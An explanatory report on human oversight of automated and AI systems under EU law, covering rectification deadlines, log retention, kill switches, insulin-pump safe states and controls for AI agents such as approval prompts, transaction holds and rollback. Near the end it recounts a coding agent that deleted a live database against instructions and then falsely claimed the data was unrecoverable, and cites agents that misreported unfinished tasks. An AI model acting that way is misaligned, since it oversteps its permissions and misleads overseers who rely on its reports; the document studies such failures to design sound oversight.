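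The two deadlines run from different dates. Suppose a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March. The platform has until 24 March to reply, but it had to rectify a wrongful suspension by 15 March. A platform that waits for complaints will often miss the deadline for rectification. Having a second person check every suspension within a few days would be safer.

The directive doesn't specify what happens after 15 March. "Not possible" more naturally describes an effect that nobody can undo, such as shifts that other couriers have already worked, than a missed deadline. A platform might argue that it can no longer rectify the decision in time, so it must compensate the courier but need not restore her account, but that reading would reward delay.

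Reopening the account on time may not make up for the whole loss either. A courier who normally earns €80 a day loses €1,120 in 14 days. Article 18 provides for compensation for damage only where the platform has infringed a right under the directive. She may have to rely on her contract or national law for the rest.

These rules cover platform work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based, and they protect self-employed people as well as employees. They also apply to systems that only support a decision, so a platform can't avoid Article 11 by having an employee approve the output. Article 11 excludes workers who also count as "business users" under a 2019 EU regulation on online platforms. Data-protection authorities enforce the data-protection aspects of Articles 7 to 11 and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit. The welfare agency is not a labour platform, so the directive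 doesn't bind it.

Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), a Hungarian news report that draws on a survey by EUobserver. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of it. In late November, eight states had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026). One was Germany, although its upper house had adopted a resolution on 25 September asking the government for a bill (Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026)).

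A directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a country puts it into national law, so a courier in Berlin probably can't yet hold a platform to the two-week limit. The Commission can take states that miss the deadline for doing this to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays with the EU's whistle-blower rules. Human Rights Watch reports that employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive, so some governments may be waiting to see whether it changes.

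### When a decision becomes final

The power to reverse decisions can also hurt the people affected by them. If the agency can reopen a grant for three years, a household that receives €600 a month could face a demand for €21,600 it has already spent. A longer period lets officers correct more errors but leaves every household unsure of its income. The agency could reduce this problem by allowing more time for corrections in the claimant's favour than for corrections against them. National law often already protects people who relied in good faith on a favourable decision.

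The agency could also delay the effects that are hardest to undo. It might stop a payment at once but wait 30 days before sending a debt notice or sharing a fraud flag. Most households would then have time to object before other organisations acted. The drawback is that a household committing fraud could keep receiving the rent subsidy for another month.

Payment rules make some transfers final. Under EU law, a payer generally can't revoke a transfer once its bank has received the order, and an instant transfer in euros arrives within about ten seconds. Other rules protect transfers between banks from being unwound if one becomes insolvent. None of this prevents the agency from paying arrears, because that is a new payment. But if it pays the wrong person, it has to ask for the money back, and the person may refuse or have nothing left. Checking the account details before payment is therefore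 more useful than a procedure for recovering the money.

### Keeping records and deleting them

Storage is affordable even if the agency keeps the documents as well as the logs. At 5 megabytes per application, 10,000 applications a month add 50 gigabytes. The GDPR is a greater constraint, because it allows organisations to keep personal data only as long as they need it. People can also ask for their data to be deleted, although an organisation can refuse if, for example, it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or for a legal claim.

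The AI Act, by contrast, requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, a minimum that may be too short for reversal. If a household discovers the error in the eighth month and the agency has deleted its logs, nobody can trace where the fraud flag went. But keeping everything for ten years would leave the agency holding the bank statements from 1.2 million applications, which someone could steal or use for another purpose.

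The agency can avoid both problems by keeping different parts of the record for different periods. It could delete the bank statements once the time for appeals and corrections has passed, but keep the case number, model version, dates, amounts and list of recipients for longer. The details it keeps are still personal data if they can be linked to the household, so the agency also needs a reason to keep them and a date for deleting them.

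The GDPR requires the agency to tell each recipient of the fraud flag about a correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The agency can't do that if it deletes the list of recipients along with the flag. It should stop using the flag immediately but keep the list until every recipient has confirmed the correction.

Restoring an old backup can undo all this work. If the database fails in May and the agency restores a copy from March, the database will list the household as a fraud suspect again. The agency therefore has to store its corrections separately from the backup and reapply them before anyone uses the restored data.

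## Limits, stops and safe states for fast systems

An officer who spots a wrong rejection on Wednesday can stop it before the letter goes out on Friday. Other systems act within minutes or seconds, so nobody can check each output first. People then have to rule out most unwanted outputs in advance by limiting what the system may do, or stop the system altogether.

### The time budget

A human refusal prevents harm only if

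detection + understanding + decision + action < time before harm.

Detection runs from the fault to the moment somebody notices it. Action ends when the refusal takes effect, which may be well after someone presses a button.

The table compares a blocked insulin pump with a faulty share-trading program. Pumps supply only rapid-acting insulin, so ketones (acids the body produces when it lacks insulin) may develop within four to six hours of an interruption, according to *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls*. The trading program sends 100 unwanted €5,000 orders a second, and the firm can absorb €1 million of them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), the EU's rules for firms that trade by algorithm, allows at most five seconds for an alert. The other times in the table are invented.

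| Stage | Blocked pump | Faulty trading program |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Understanding | 15 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Decision | 5 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Action | 40 minutes, until injected insulin starts to work | 2 seconds |
| Total | 2 hours | 32 seconds |
| Time before harm | 4 hours | 2 seconds |

The wearer has two hours to spare if she is awake. If the pump blocks at 23:00 and she sleeps through the alarm until 7:00, she is four hours late. A designer should therefore base the time budget on a slow response instead of an average one.

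Nobody at the trading firm can act fast enough to meet the budget. The program has sent orders worth €2.5 million when the alert appears, and €16 million by the time the trader acts. Training might halve the 20 seconds, but even an instant response to the alert would come three seconds too late.

DIN's table of contents for the draft European standard on human oversight lists the clauses on reaction time and on the infeasibility of real-time intervention under risk management. A provider would therefore probably have to work out a time budget as part of its risk assessment.

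A provider shouldn't be able to claim that human override is infeasible if it chose the system's speed itself. If the welfare agency's software sends rejection letters one second after scoring, officers have no time to refuse, but no applicant needs a rejection that quickly. Delaying the letters by two days solves the problem, though this fix wouldn't work for insulin delivery, where such a delay would kill people.

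### Limits set in advance

The trading rules are a useful model, although the AI Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include trading. Before a firm deploys a trading algorithm, it must limit the number of financial instruments and exchanges, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of the algorithm's positions. Software then checks each order and blocks any outside the limits.

A ceiling on individual orders wouldn't stop the faulty program, because a €5,000 order is ordinary. The European Commission's regulation therefore also requires a throttle, which counts how often the program has applied a strategy. After a set number of repetitions, the system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. A throttle set at 100 orders would stop the faulty program after one second, with €500,000 in orders placed.

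Limits also block some good orders. A firm may still send a blocked order, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. In effect, doubtful orders go through a slower process while ordinary orders go ahead.

A slower mode works only if waiting is safe. Suppose an insulin pump requires the wearer to confirm any dose above three units. If it holds the whole dose while she sleeps, she gets none of it. It would be better to give the first three units and hold the rest.

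The welfare agency could set a limit on a whole day's outputs. Suppose the system normally recommends rejecting 40% of the 500 daily applications. That is an average of 200 rejections a day, with a standard deviation of about 11. If the agency holds all rejection letters on any day with more than 233 rejections, chance alone will trigger the limit about once every three or four years. A fault that adds 100 rejections a day will almost certainly trigger it on the first day. But if the income error adds only ten a day, it will take about 60 working days on average to trigger the limit, and by then about 600 households will have received a wrong rejection.

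Finding small, steady faults therefore requires a review of past batches. Trading firms have to compare their own logs with the records of exchanges and brokers, in real time where those records arrive in real time. The draft standard has a clause on "Retrospective review measures", as well as clauses on intervention after an alert and on continuous monitoring. At the agency, an officer could compare each month's rejections with the previous month's by type of income, which would reveal the fault affecting insurance payouts much sooner than the daily total would.

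### Deciding "in any particular situation"

Article 14(4)(d) of the AI Act gives the overseer the power to refuse an output "in any particular situation". A risk manager who sets a limit in advance doesn't know what orders the program will later send, so on a literal reading she has not made a decision in any particular situation. If a limit were always enough, a provider could set a generous one before supplying the system and claim that the overseer had accepted every output within it.

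On the other hand, the overseer needs these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act can hardly require someone to refuse an order within two seconds. Recital 75 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 75*) also allows for systems that safely interrupt themselves, but it explains Article 15's robustness requirement, so it supports limits as a safety measure without showing that they satisfy Article 14.

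The better reading is probably that a limit can replace the refusal of a single output only where no person could act in time, and that the overseer must keep whatever choices remain. A trader who expects a volatile announcement at 14:00 can switch the program off at 13:55. A pump wearer can take over manually before a long run. Both are deciding in a particular situation, but in advance. They can do this only if the provider lets them tighten the limits or switch the system off themselves.

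Some systems may fail even this test. If a wrong output could kill someone, and neither a limit nor a person can prevent it, the provider has to slow the system down or accept that it may not comply.

### Why "off" is not a safe state for an insulin pump

In its guide to Article 14, AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, gives the example of a smart insulin pump whose doses a doctor validates before the patient takes them. In a companion guide, however, AESIA (2025) says the pump delivers insulin automatically and sends alarms to the patient and the doctor. A pump that adjusts its dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. At a minute each, a doctor would spend almost five hours a day approving them for one patient. With the automatic design, she can realistically approve only the settings, such as the target blood sugar and the maximum dose.

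AESIA's guide to Article 14 calls for the stop function in Article 14(4)(e) to deactivate the system immediately, backed by a plan for continuing the work. Its robustness guide adds an automatic shutdown if nobody answers an alert within a safe time set by the provider. This suits a trading program. But if a pump's shutdown cuts off the insulin, a wearer who sleeps through the alarm is in more danger than before, because the four hours start when the insulin stops.

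For an insulin pump, the safe state is usually a simpler mode. When a patient is unwell with high ketones, *Diabetes and technology* advises switching an automated system to manual mode. The glucose sensor then stops communicating with the pump, which keeps running as a standalone device.

Manual mode isn't always safe either. If the wearer's blood sugar is already dangerously low, more insulin makes it worse, and briefly pausing delivery is better. The designer therefore has to specify at least two safe states and the reading used to choose between them. If the sensor has failed, the device has to wake the wearer and prompt her to test her blood instead.

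### What a trading stop leaves undone

Article 12 of the trading regulation requires a firm to have a "kill functionality" so that in an emergency it can immediately cancel "any or all of its unexecuted orders" on every trading venue it is connected to. The same wording has applied since 3 January 2018, according to Better Regulation's *Article 12 Kill functionality*. *Kill functionality* (2017), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, also describes an ability to pull outstanding orders immediately from any or all trading venues.

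Suppose the trader cancels everything after 32 seconds. The program has sent 3,200 orders, of which 2,700 have gone through. The stop cancels the other 500, but the firm still owns €13.5 million of shares it never wanted. If their price falls by 2%, the firm loses €270,000. Selling them all at once could push the price down further.

The firm probably can't have those trades undone. Under the EU rules for exchanges, reproduced in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a trading venue can cancel completed transactions if its own volatility controls or trading system malfunction, which is different from a fault in the firm's program. As a backup for the stop itself, the exchange can cancel the firm's unexecuted orders on request if the firm is technically unable to do so.

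Cancelling orders also doesn't switch off the program, which could send another 100 in the next second, so the firm should block new orders before cancelling the old ones. Even then, the firm may cancel an order meant to limit its risk. For example, if it has bought shares and is about to sell a matching contract, cancelling that sale leaves it fully exposed to a fall in the price.

The regulation covers these problems in a separate article on business continuity. Firms need arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, other ways to manage outstanding orders and positions, and a policy on when to use the kill function. They must also be able to shut down without causing disorderly trading. Settling the policy in advance shortens the decision stage of the time budget because the trader doesn't have to find a manager while orders accumulate.

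### Stopping only part of a system

Under Article 12, a firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. It can then stop one faulty algorithm and leave the others running.

The welfare agency can do the same if it labels its outputs well enough. Once officers know that the income error affects only applications with a large one-off payment, they can take those out of the system and let it score the rest. This keeps the manual workload small, but it works only if the diagnosis is right. Until someone has confirmed the cause, the agency should take out more applications than seems necessary.

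If a benefits system has to stop all scoring, its safe state should keep paying existing benefits and send out no rejection letters, debt notices or fraud flags. New applications then go to officers, if there are enough officers to handle them.

### Doing the work without the system

Suppose an application takes 45 minutes to decide without the system. The agency's four reviewing officers could decide about 43 of the 500 that arrive each day, and after two weeks about 4,600 households would be waiting. If the fault harms ten households a day, a sensible manager with a stop button and the authority to press it would still leave the system running, because stopping it would do more harm than the fault. An agency that has dismissed the people who could decide applications by hand can't in practice decline to use its system.

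The fallback procedure therefore has to be part of the design from the start. If 300 of the 500 daily applications are renewals, the agency could extend those benefits for three months, where national law allows, and decide only the 200 new claims. Those claims would take 150 hours of work a day, or about 19 officers. The agency could borrow the other 15 officers from neighbouring agencies or its other departments, but only if it has arranged this beforehand and those officers still know the rules.

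Pump wearers need a fallback too. *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital*, a British guideline, reports that all pump users are advised to keep a supply of their old insulin pens for emergencies. Manufacturers can typically replace a broken pump within 24 hours, so the pens have to last about a day. The pens also have to be close by, because *Diabetes and technology* says that a patient who switches from a pump to injections or a drip should get the other insulin within an hour of stopping the pump. A patient who keeps her pens at home and works 90 minutes away would miss that limit if her pump broke at work.

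### Keeping the skill alive

If 15% of officers leave each year, 44% of those who worked there before the system arrived will remain after five years (0.85⁵). Their replacements may never have decided a claim without a score. Those who remain will be out of practice, and the rules on income and residence will have changed.

The AI Act requires overseers to be competent, but Article 26 doesn't specify how deployers should keep them competent. The trading regulation is more explicit, requiring firms to keep their staff's skills up to date through continuous training and to evaluate those skills regularly. AESIA comes close to this for AI systems in its robustness guide, where it expects deployers to have, or train, people who can carry out the provider's plans for "safe failure".

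Agencies can run drills to test whether officers notice errors. AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs, such as an amount of aid that doesn't match a family's income. This mode belongs only in a test environment, because a planted error in the live system could harm a real family. Officers who know they are being tested will probably be more alert than usual, so good results may not carry over to their everyday work.

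The second drill tests whether officers can work without the system. Once a month, the agency could withhold the scores for 25 randomly chosen applications and have the four officers decide them by hand. Each officer would decide about six files, and the work would take about 19 hours in total. The agency would learn how long a manual decision now takes and how often officers agree with one another. Six files a month may be too few to keep officers in practice. If so, the agency should withhold more scores.

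A drill should also include the stop itself. Trading firms must test their continuity arrangements every year and check that their systems and controls can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. They must also test from time to time whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. If the agency ran a similar test, it might find that the only person who can suspend the scoring system is on holiday and can't be reached.

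### The test for restarting

A system that runs without error messages may still contain the fault that made someone stop it. Doctors guard against this when they move a patient from an insulin drip back to a pump. *Diabetes and technology* recommends running both for 60 minutes while checking that glucose and ketones are not rising, so that the drip stops only after the pump has been shown to work.

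The agency can likewise have officers continue to decide applications by hand while the repaired system scores them in the background and somebody compares the results. If 300 files show no income errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of files. At that rate, a month's 10,000 applications would contain about 100 errors.

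A random sample is also a poor test for a rare fault. If only one applicant in 200 has received an insurance payout, 300 random files will contain one or two such cases, and the system could pass without anyone having tested the repair. The agency should deliberately include files with large one-off payments, starting with those the system got wrong before.

It should then restart in stages. The trading regulation's recitals recommend cautious limits and closer monitoring whenever a firm introduces an algorithm, even one that has already worked well on another exchange. The agency could begin with 50 applications a day and hold every rejection for an officer to review. Scoring the whole backlog of 4,600 on the first night would send officers more files than they could read, at the stage when careful review matters most.

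## AI agents, whose outputs are actions

The welfare agency's scoring system returns one recommendation per application, so an officer who overrides it knows what she is rejecting. An AI agent pursues a goal by planning steps and carrying them out with software tools such as email, databases and payment systems. A language model usually chooses each step.

Suppose the agency replaces the scoring system with an agent that handles each application from start to finish. For a renewal, it reads the bank statement, enters the income, checks it against the limit, updates the case file, stops the payment, emails the household and sends a fraud flag to the housing office. That takes about 20 actions and perhaps a minute.

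### One mistake, 20 actions

If the agent enters an insurance payout as monthly income in its second action, the other 18 actions can all be correct responses to a wrong figure. An officer who has to approve the email sees a polite message that matches the case file. If she cancels it, the household still loses its payment and the housing office still gets the flag. To prevent both, she would have to find the second action and refuse everything that followed from it.

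An agent is more likely to make such errors on longer tasks. If each action has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an agent that takes 20 actions has a 67% chance of getting them all right.

Some harm comes from a series of actions and can't be seen in any one of them. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision.

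There is also very little time to override the agent, because the flag may reach the housing office seconds after the agent misreads the statement. A trading firm can cap the price and number of orders, but no simple limit can separate a justified fraud flag from a mistaken one.

### Whether Article 14 assumes too much control

The AI Act doesn't mention agents, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents meet every part of the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments". Article 14 applies to an agent, as to any other AI system, only if its use is high-risk, so it usually doesn't cover agents that write software.

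*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that Article 14(4) presupposes control over high-risk agents that is hard to establish in practice. The provision assumes that an overseer can follow what the agent is doing in real time, and that someone can halt or reverse its actions. But agents may work faster than people can follow, and may pass tasks to other agents. A rollback needs a defined safe state to return to, which may not exist once an agent has done something irreversible. An automatic shutdown works only if someone has predicted what should trigger it.

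The point about shutdowns applies less to a stop button, since an officer can press one without having predicted the fault. The point about rollback is stronger, because stopping the agency's agent after action 12 could leave a household with a closed claim and no letter explaining why.

Gardhouse and colleagues also observe that close oversight removes much of the reason for using an agent. That commercial problem doesn't excuse a provider, just as choosing an unnecessarily fast system wouldn't. The argument shows that some agents may be unable to comply, but not that the article can't apply to them.

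Nannini and colleagues take the more practical view that what the Act requires depends on the risk that remains after other safeguards, so a person doesn't have to approve every action in advance. If an action is irreversible and that risk would be unacceptable, checking afterwards isn't enough. The provider needs confirmation prompts, an undo function where technically feasible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust. The agency therefore has to list everything the agent can do to the outside world before deciding which actions an officer must approve.

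### Setting the rules in advance

Baum and colleagues propose that people oversee agents mainly before the agents act. The person in charge writes a "normative agenda" that sets out the agent's purpose, what it may and may not do, which considerations should guide it when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand over to a person. After each period of work, she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

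At the agency, the agenda might let the agent request missing documents but forbid it to contact an applicant's employer. It might rank a household's need for uninterrupted income above speed in closing a case. It might also require the agent to hand over a case when reported income suddenly doubles.

This counts as oversight only if the system meets three conditions. The agenda must allow for reasons and exceptions as well as fixed rules. People must be able to compare the agent's actions with the agenda, which they couldn't do from a huge volume of unreadable justifications. And revisions to the agenda must reach the agent reliably and soon enough to affect its next round of work. Baum and colleagues match these conditions to points (a), (c), (d) and (e) of Article 14(4) and call their approach "prima facie compatible" with the article.

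That seems right for most of the list. An officer can monitor and interpret an agent better if she knows which rules it was meant to follow, and a handover gives her a chance to override an action before it takes effect. But the approach gives her no way to "reverse" an action afterward, because revising the agenda changes only what the agent does later. If the agent has already forwarded a confidential manuscript, the recipient still has it, and the students whose meetings it declined still have no supervision.

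Baum and colleagues want rules set in advance to complement intervention during and after the work. They also hold the person in charge answerable for harm even when she did nothing wrong. But holding her answerable doesn't undo the harm, and they leave compensation as a separate question. A provider that relied on an agenda alone would therefore still need another way to meet the legal requirement that outputs can be reversed.

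The Act can treat a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, and Baum and colleagues consider it unsettled whether writing an agenda could make a deployer a provider in this way. An agency that plans to rewrite the agent's rules every month would want an answer first.

They add that organisations should defer using a high-risk agent that needs this kind of oversight but can't yet meet the three conditions. They leave open whether using it anyway would breach Article 14.

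### Approving every action

The most direct safeguard is to require the agent to get approval before every action. With 500 applications a day and 20 actions each, the agency's officers would receive 10,000 requests a day. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them would take 83 hours and occupy more than ten officers full time.

Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show whether users read the requests, since most may be harmless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful and a user refuses 70. If she reads carefully, those 70 could include all 20 harmful requests, but if she refuses at random, they would include only one or two on average.

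Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving actions to watching and stepping in. That may be sensible for a programmer who can discard a bad edit, but an officer who steps in after a fraud flag has been sent is too late. A provider therefore shouldn't assume that users will still be using an approval prompt a year after launch.

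Even a careful reader may miss harm that comes from a combination of actions, because each request shows only one. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a computer failure by reading logs that contain a secret access key. It then summarises the logs and posts a notice to the staff chat. Each step is routine, but together they can expose the key.

### Approval by class of action

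Officers could review far fewer requests if the agent needed approval only for actions that cannot be undone. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) presents software that sits between an agent and its tools and handles each action according to how reversible it is. The software groups related actions into a transaction, which either goes through as a whole or is cancelled.

| Class | What the software does | Example at the agency |
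|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Carries out the action at once and compensates for it if the transaction fails | Changing the income figure in the case file |
| Can wait in a buffer | Stores the change and applies it only if the transaction succeeds | Saving a draft letter |
| Irreversible | Holds the action until the transaction succeeds | Emailing the household or sending the fraud flag |

In a test with emails, Atomix released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. It releases a message, without asking a person, once it has checked that the transaction is complete and no earlier conflicting work is pending. But it allows an extra check just before release, where the agency could require an officer's approval. The list of actions is fixed by then, so the agent can't add to it after she approves it.

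If a fifth of the 500 daily applications reach an irreversible action, the agency's four reviewing officers will have 100 reviews a day, which is no more than they already handle.

The result depends on classifying each action correctly, and an action's class can change once another office has received a copy of the data. An action that is easy to reverse can still do harm, so the agency should hold any action that takes money from someone, even if a computer could easily undo it.

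An agent can continue with other actions while one is on hold. Nannini and colleagues suggest suspending only the steps that depend on the held action and checking those steps again before they run. For example, the agent could still request a missing document while an officer considers the fraud flag.

### Plans and trial runs

An agent can also list its intended steps before it starts, so that an officer reviews one plan instead of 20 requests. This suits routine tasks. But the agent chooses later steps based on earlier results, so it may depart from the plan. If it does, the software should pause it and request a new approval. Approving a plan also doesn't prevent errors in carrying it out. For example, an officer could approve "read the bank statement, enter the income, apply the limit", and the agent could then misread the statement.

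A trial run shows the overseer what the agent has done. Cordon makes local changes in a copy of the agency's files and queues outgoing messages. When the task is finished, it checks the whole sequence of actions, including which results came from which sources. It then either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards everything.

Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 tasks that each led to a forbidden effect. Without protection, all 45 effects occurred. Methods based on existing defences stopped 14, and Cordon stopped all 45. In separate tests of cancelled tasks, Cordon restored the files in a median of about 4 milliseconds.

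Cordon's automatic check would probably not catch the insurance payout, because rejecting an applicant with a high recorded income breaks no rule. But its record of sources could help an officer. If the screen shows that the rejection was based on an income of €2,400 taken from a particular line of the bank statement, she can check that line before the agency sends anything out.

Trial runs are harder when the agent needs a reply. The agent can continue after being told that an email is in the queue, but the household can't reply until the email is sent. The agency would have to divide the work into stages and have an officer release the first batch of messages before the agent starts the next stage.

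### Checkpoints and rollback

A checkpoint saves the state of the work so that someone can return to it. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves a checkpoint each time the language model makes a decision. Each checkpoint contains the agent's files and its context, which is the instructions and results the model works from. When the agent gets stuck, it picks an earlier checkpoint and restarts from there with a summary of what went wrong.

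The evaluation of AgentRewind covered 82 engineering tasks. When the agent carried on after an error, GPT-5.4 completed 62% of the tasks and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 34%. Both models completed more with AgentRewind, which also did better than restarting the task or having another model screen each action for safety.

In this design the agent decides when to return to an earlier checkpoint. Article 14 gives that power to the overseer, so a provider would have to let her choose the checkpoint too. The method restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, including the agency's payment, email and flag.

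The agent's long-term memory needs its own rollback. If an officer restores a benefit but the agent's notes still list the household's income as €2,400, the agent may stop the benefit again next month. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a complete copy of an agent's memory after every change and lets a user restore an earlier copy by describing it in ordinary language. Restoring a copy replaces the whole memory, so the agency would also lose whatever the agent had correctly recorded since then, unless someone added it back. Like AgentRewind, ChronoMem does not reverse outside effects.

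Such tools are still rare. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any form of rollback, and even fewer could undo an effect in the outside world.

### How much the tests recovered

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on customer-service tasks for an online shop and made 30% of the agent's tool calls fail. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving duplicates or half-finished changes. Replaying from a checkpoint completed 16, so the test shows no real difference between the two. The other methods, including compensating actions alone, completed at most 7% of the tasks. Atomix's advantage over checkpoints is that it holds back irreversible actions, such as sending an email, which restoring the agent's state can't undo.

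A more specific problem arises when an action succeeds but its confirmation is lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran each task once normally and once with a lost confirmation. The agents completed 84% of the normal runs, but on the tasks they could do normally, they recovered from the lost confirmation only 47% of the time. When they just tried again, they duplicated the action in 53% of all trials.

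The usual protection against repeats is to give each action a unique number. This raised recovery from 43% to 53%, but with only 12 tasks the difference could be due to chance. On the three tasks where the receiving system recognised the numbers, recovery was 100% with no duplicates. Most of the other systems ignored them. A provider can add the numbers to its agent, but they only help if the bank or housing office checks them.

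The main study used two small open models, though Sah and colleagues report the same gap between normal performance and recovery in commercial ones. The main study and the Atomix test both measured recovery from technical faults. Neither tested the case Article 14 describes, in which an overseer decides that a successful action was wrong and orders its reversal. Recovery is probably harder in that case, because other people may have already acted on the result. But the confirmation of a payment reversal can also get lost, so an agent that can't handle a lost confirmation can't be trusted with reversals either.

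*NaSh* (2025) proposes building reversal into the agent's tools. Each tool would come with a matching "undo" command, and each response would state whether the action could be undone and until when. If one task uses several tools, the earliest deadline applies. Suppose the agency can recall a payment instruction until 17:00 and a fraud flag until 23:00. The officer's screen would show that she can undo the whole task until 17:00. This is only a proposal, and it needs the cooperation of every organisation whose tools the agent uses, but it comes closest to giving an overseer a usable power to reverse what an agent has done.

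### A deleted database

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin reported that a Replit coding agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told the agent to make no changes without permission. The agent then told him the data was unrecoverable, but he tried the rollback function and it worked.

His instruction failed because it was only text that the model could disregard. Nannini and colleagues make the same point about telling a model not to delete files, and recommend removing its technical ability to delete them. If the agent's login had given it read-only access to the live database, the deletion would have been impossible.

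Approval by class would also have helped if the software treated deleting live data as irreversible and held the command for Lemkin. Requiring approval for every action might have worked if he was still reading the requests by then. Previewing a plan probably wouldn't have helped, because nobody would have put the deletion in the plan, unless the software blocked steps outside it. A trial run would have confined the damage to a copy of the data. Replit later announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and that it was working on a mode for planning with the agent without letting it change anything.

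The rollback restored the data, but Lemkin might have given up if he had believed the agent. Baum and colleagues cite a study in which other agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished. An overseer therefore needs a rollback control that works without the agent, and a list of available checkpoints that comes directly from the database.

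## Logs, override rates and tests

Jason Lemkin didn't know his rollback would work until he tried it, after the agent had deleted his database. An agency should know beforehand whether an officer's refusal will take effect. Records of real overrides provide some of the evidence, but the rest has to come from tests because some failures leave no trace in everyday work.

### What an override record should hold

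A log entry that reads "officer changed reject to grant" shows that somebody used the override, but not whether the officer had a good reason or whether the household got its money. A useful record has six fields.

| Field | The application that scored 31 | What the agency can check |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer saw | A score of 31, "reject", monthly income of €2,400, no warning | Whether the screen gave her a chance to notice the error |
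| Model version | 4.2 | Which other applications may have the same fault |
| Time available | She opened the file on Wednesday at 10:04, and the letter was due out on Friday at 17:00 | Whether she could still prevent the effect |
| Action taken | "Grant" over "reject", saved at 10:16 | Whether she overrode, disregarded or reversed the output |
| Reason | One-off insurance payout counted as monthly income | Whether the fault lies in the data, the model or the rules |
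| Final effect | €600 paid on the first of the month, no rejection letter | Whether the refusal worked |

In a post on a European Commission discussion forum, *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Phiri (2026) asks whether a hospital could show six months later what a clinician saw when she overrode a high-confidence recommendation. Royce Priem replies that two of the facts, what she saw and whether she could still intervene, exist only at the moment of the decision. If the software doesn't save them then, nobody can reconstruct them. A screen image takes perhaps 200 kilobytes, so saving one for each of the agency's 10,000 monthly applications would take about 2 gigabytes a month.

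The officer should also write down her reason at the time, because people can adjust a reason later to suit the outcome. Another forum user suggests leaving the record-keeping to monitoring software, which could log the times and the version number, but the officer would still have to write down her reason.

AESIA expects the system to record both what it proposed or did and what the responsible person finally did. Those records don't show whether the money arrived, so data on the final effect has to come from the payment system rather than the officer's screen.

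*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* includes a question about how a provider logs overrides and reversals. It also has several about the log itself, including whether anyone audits it for completeness and whether old entries stay compatible when the format changes. If a new release renames the "reason" field, last year's overrides could drop out of the agency's statistics without anyone noticing.

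The agency should keep the same record for recommendations that officers accept. Otherwise it can study the overrides but not the errors that officers let through.

### Article 12 and the draft logging standard

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying when the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation.

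The article doesn't mention overrides, and it requires only remote biometric identification systems to log who checked a result. It is still better read as requiring the provider of a benefits system to log overrides as well as scores, because 40 overrides for the same misread payout are about as clear a sign of risk as an agency will get. But the designer can decide whether to record the officer's reason, what she saw and what happened afterwards.

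The draft European standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, went out for comment on 28 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 May 2027. Its definition of traceability concerns the system more than the overseer. Logs must let an authority or the provider verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agency's logs could meet this requirement and still not show that an overseer's refusal took effect. The contents list has a heading for people involved in review only under remote biometric identification. Overrides would fit best under the events that help deployers monitor the system.

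The draft's definition of an event is more helpful because it includes an expected change that does not occur. If an officer saves "grant" and the payment still stops, the missing payment counts as an event, even though a log of what the software did would have no entry for it. The draft's retention rule is also more helpful. Where a harm is irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could be much longer than the Act's six-month minimum for deployers.

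### Why an override rate proves little

An override rate does not prove that officers are overseeing the system, though an agency with good logs can easily calculate one and may want to present it as proof. Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of 10,000 cases. One officer catches 60% of its errors but also overrides 2% of its correct outputs. Another picks cases to override at random.

| | Careful officer | Random officer |
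|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs overridden, out of 500 | 300 | about 25 |
| Correct outputs overridden, out of 9,500 | 190 | about 465 |
| Override rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Decisions that end up wrong | 3.9% | 9.4% |

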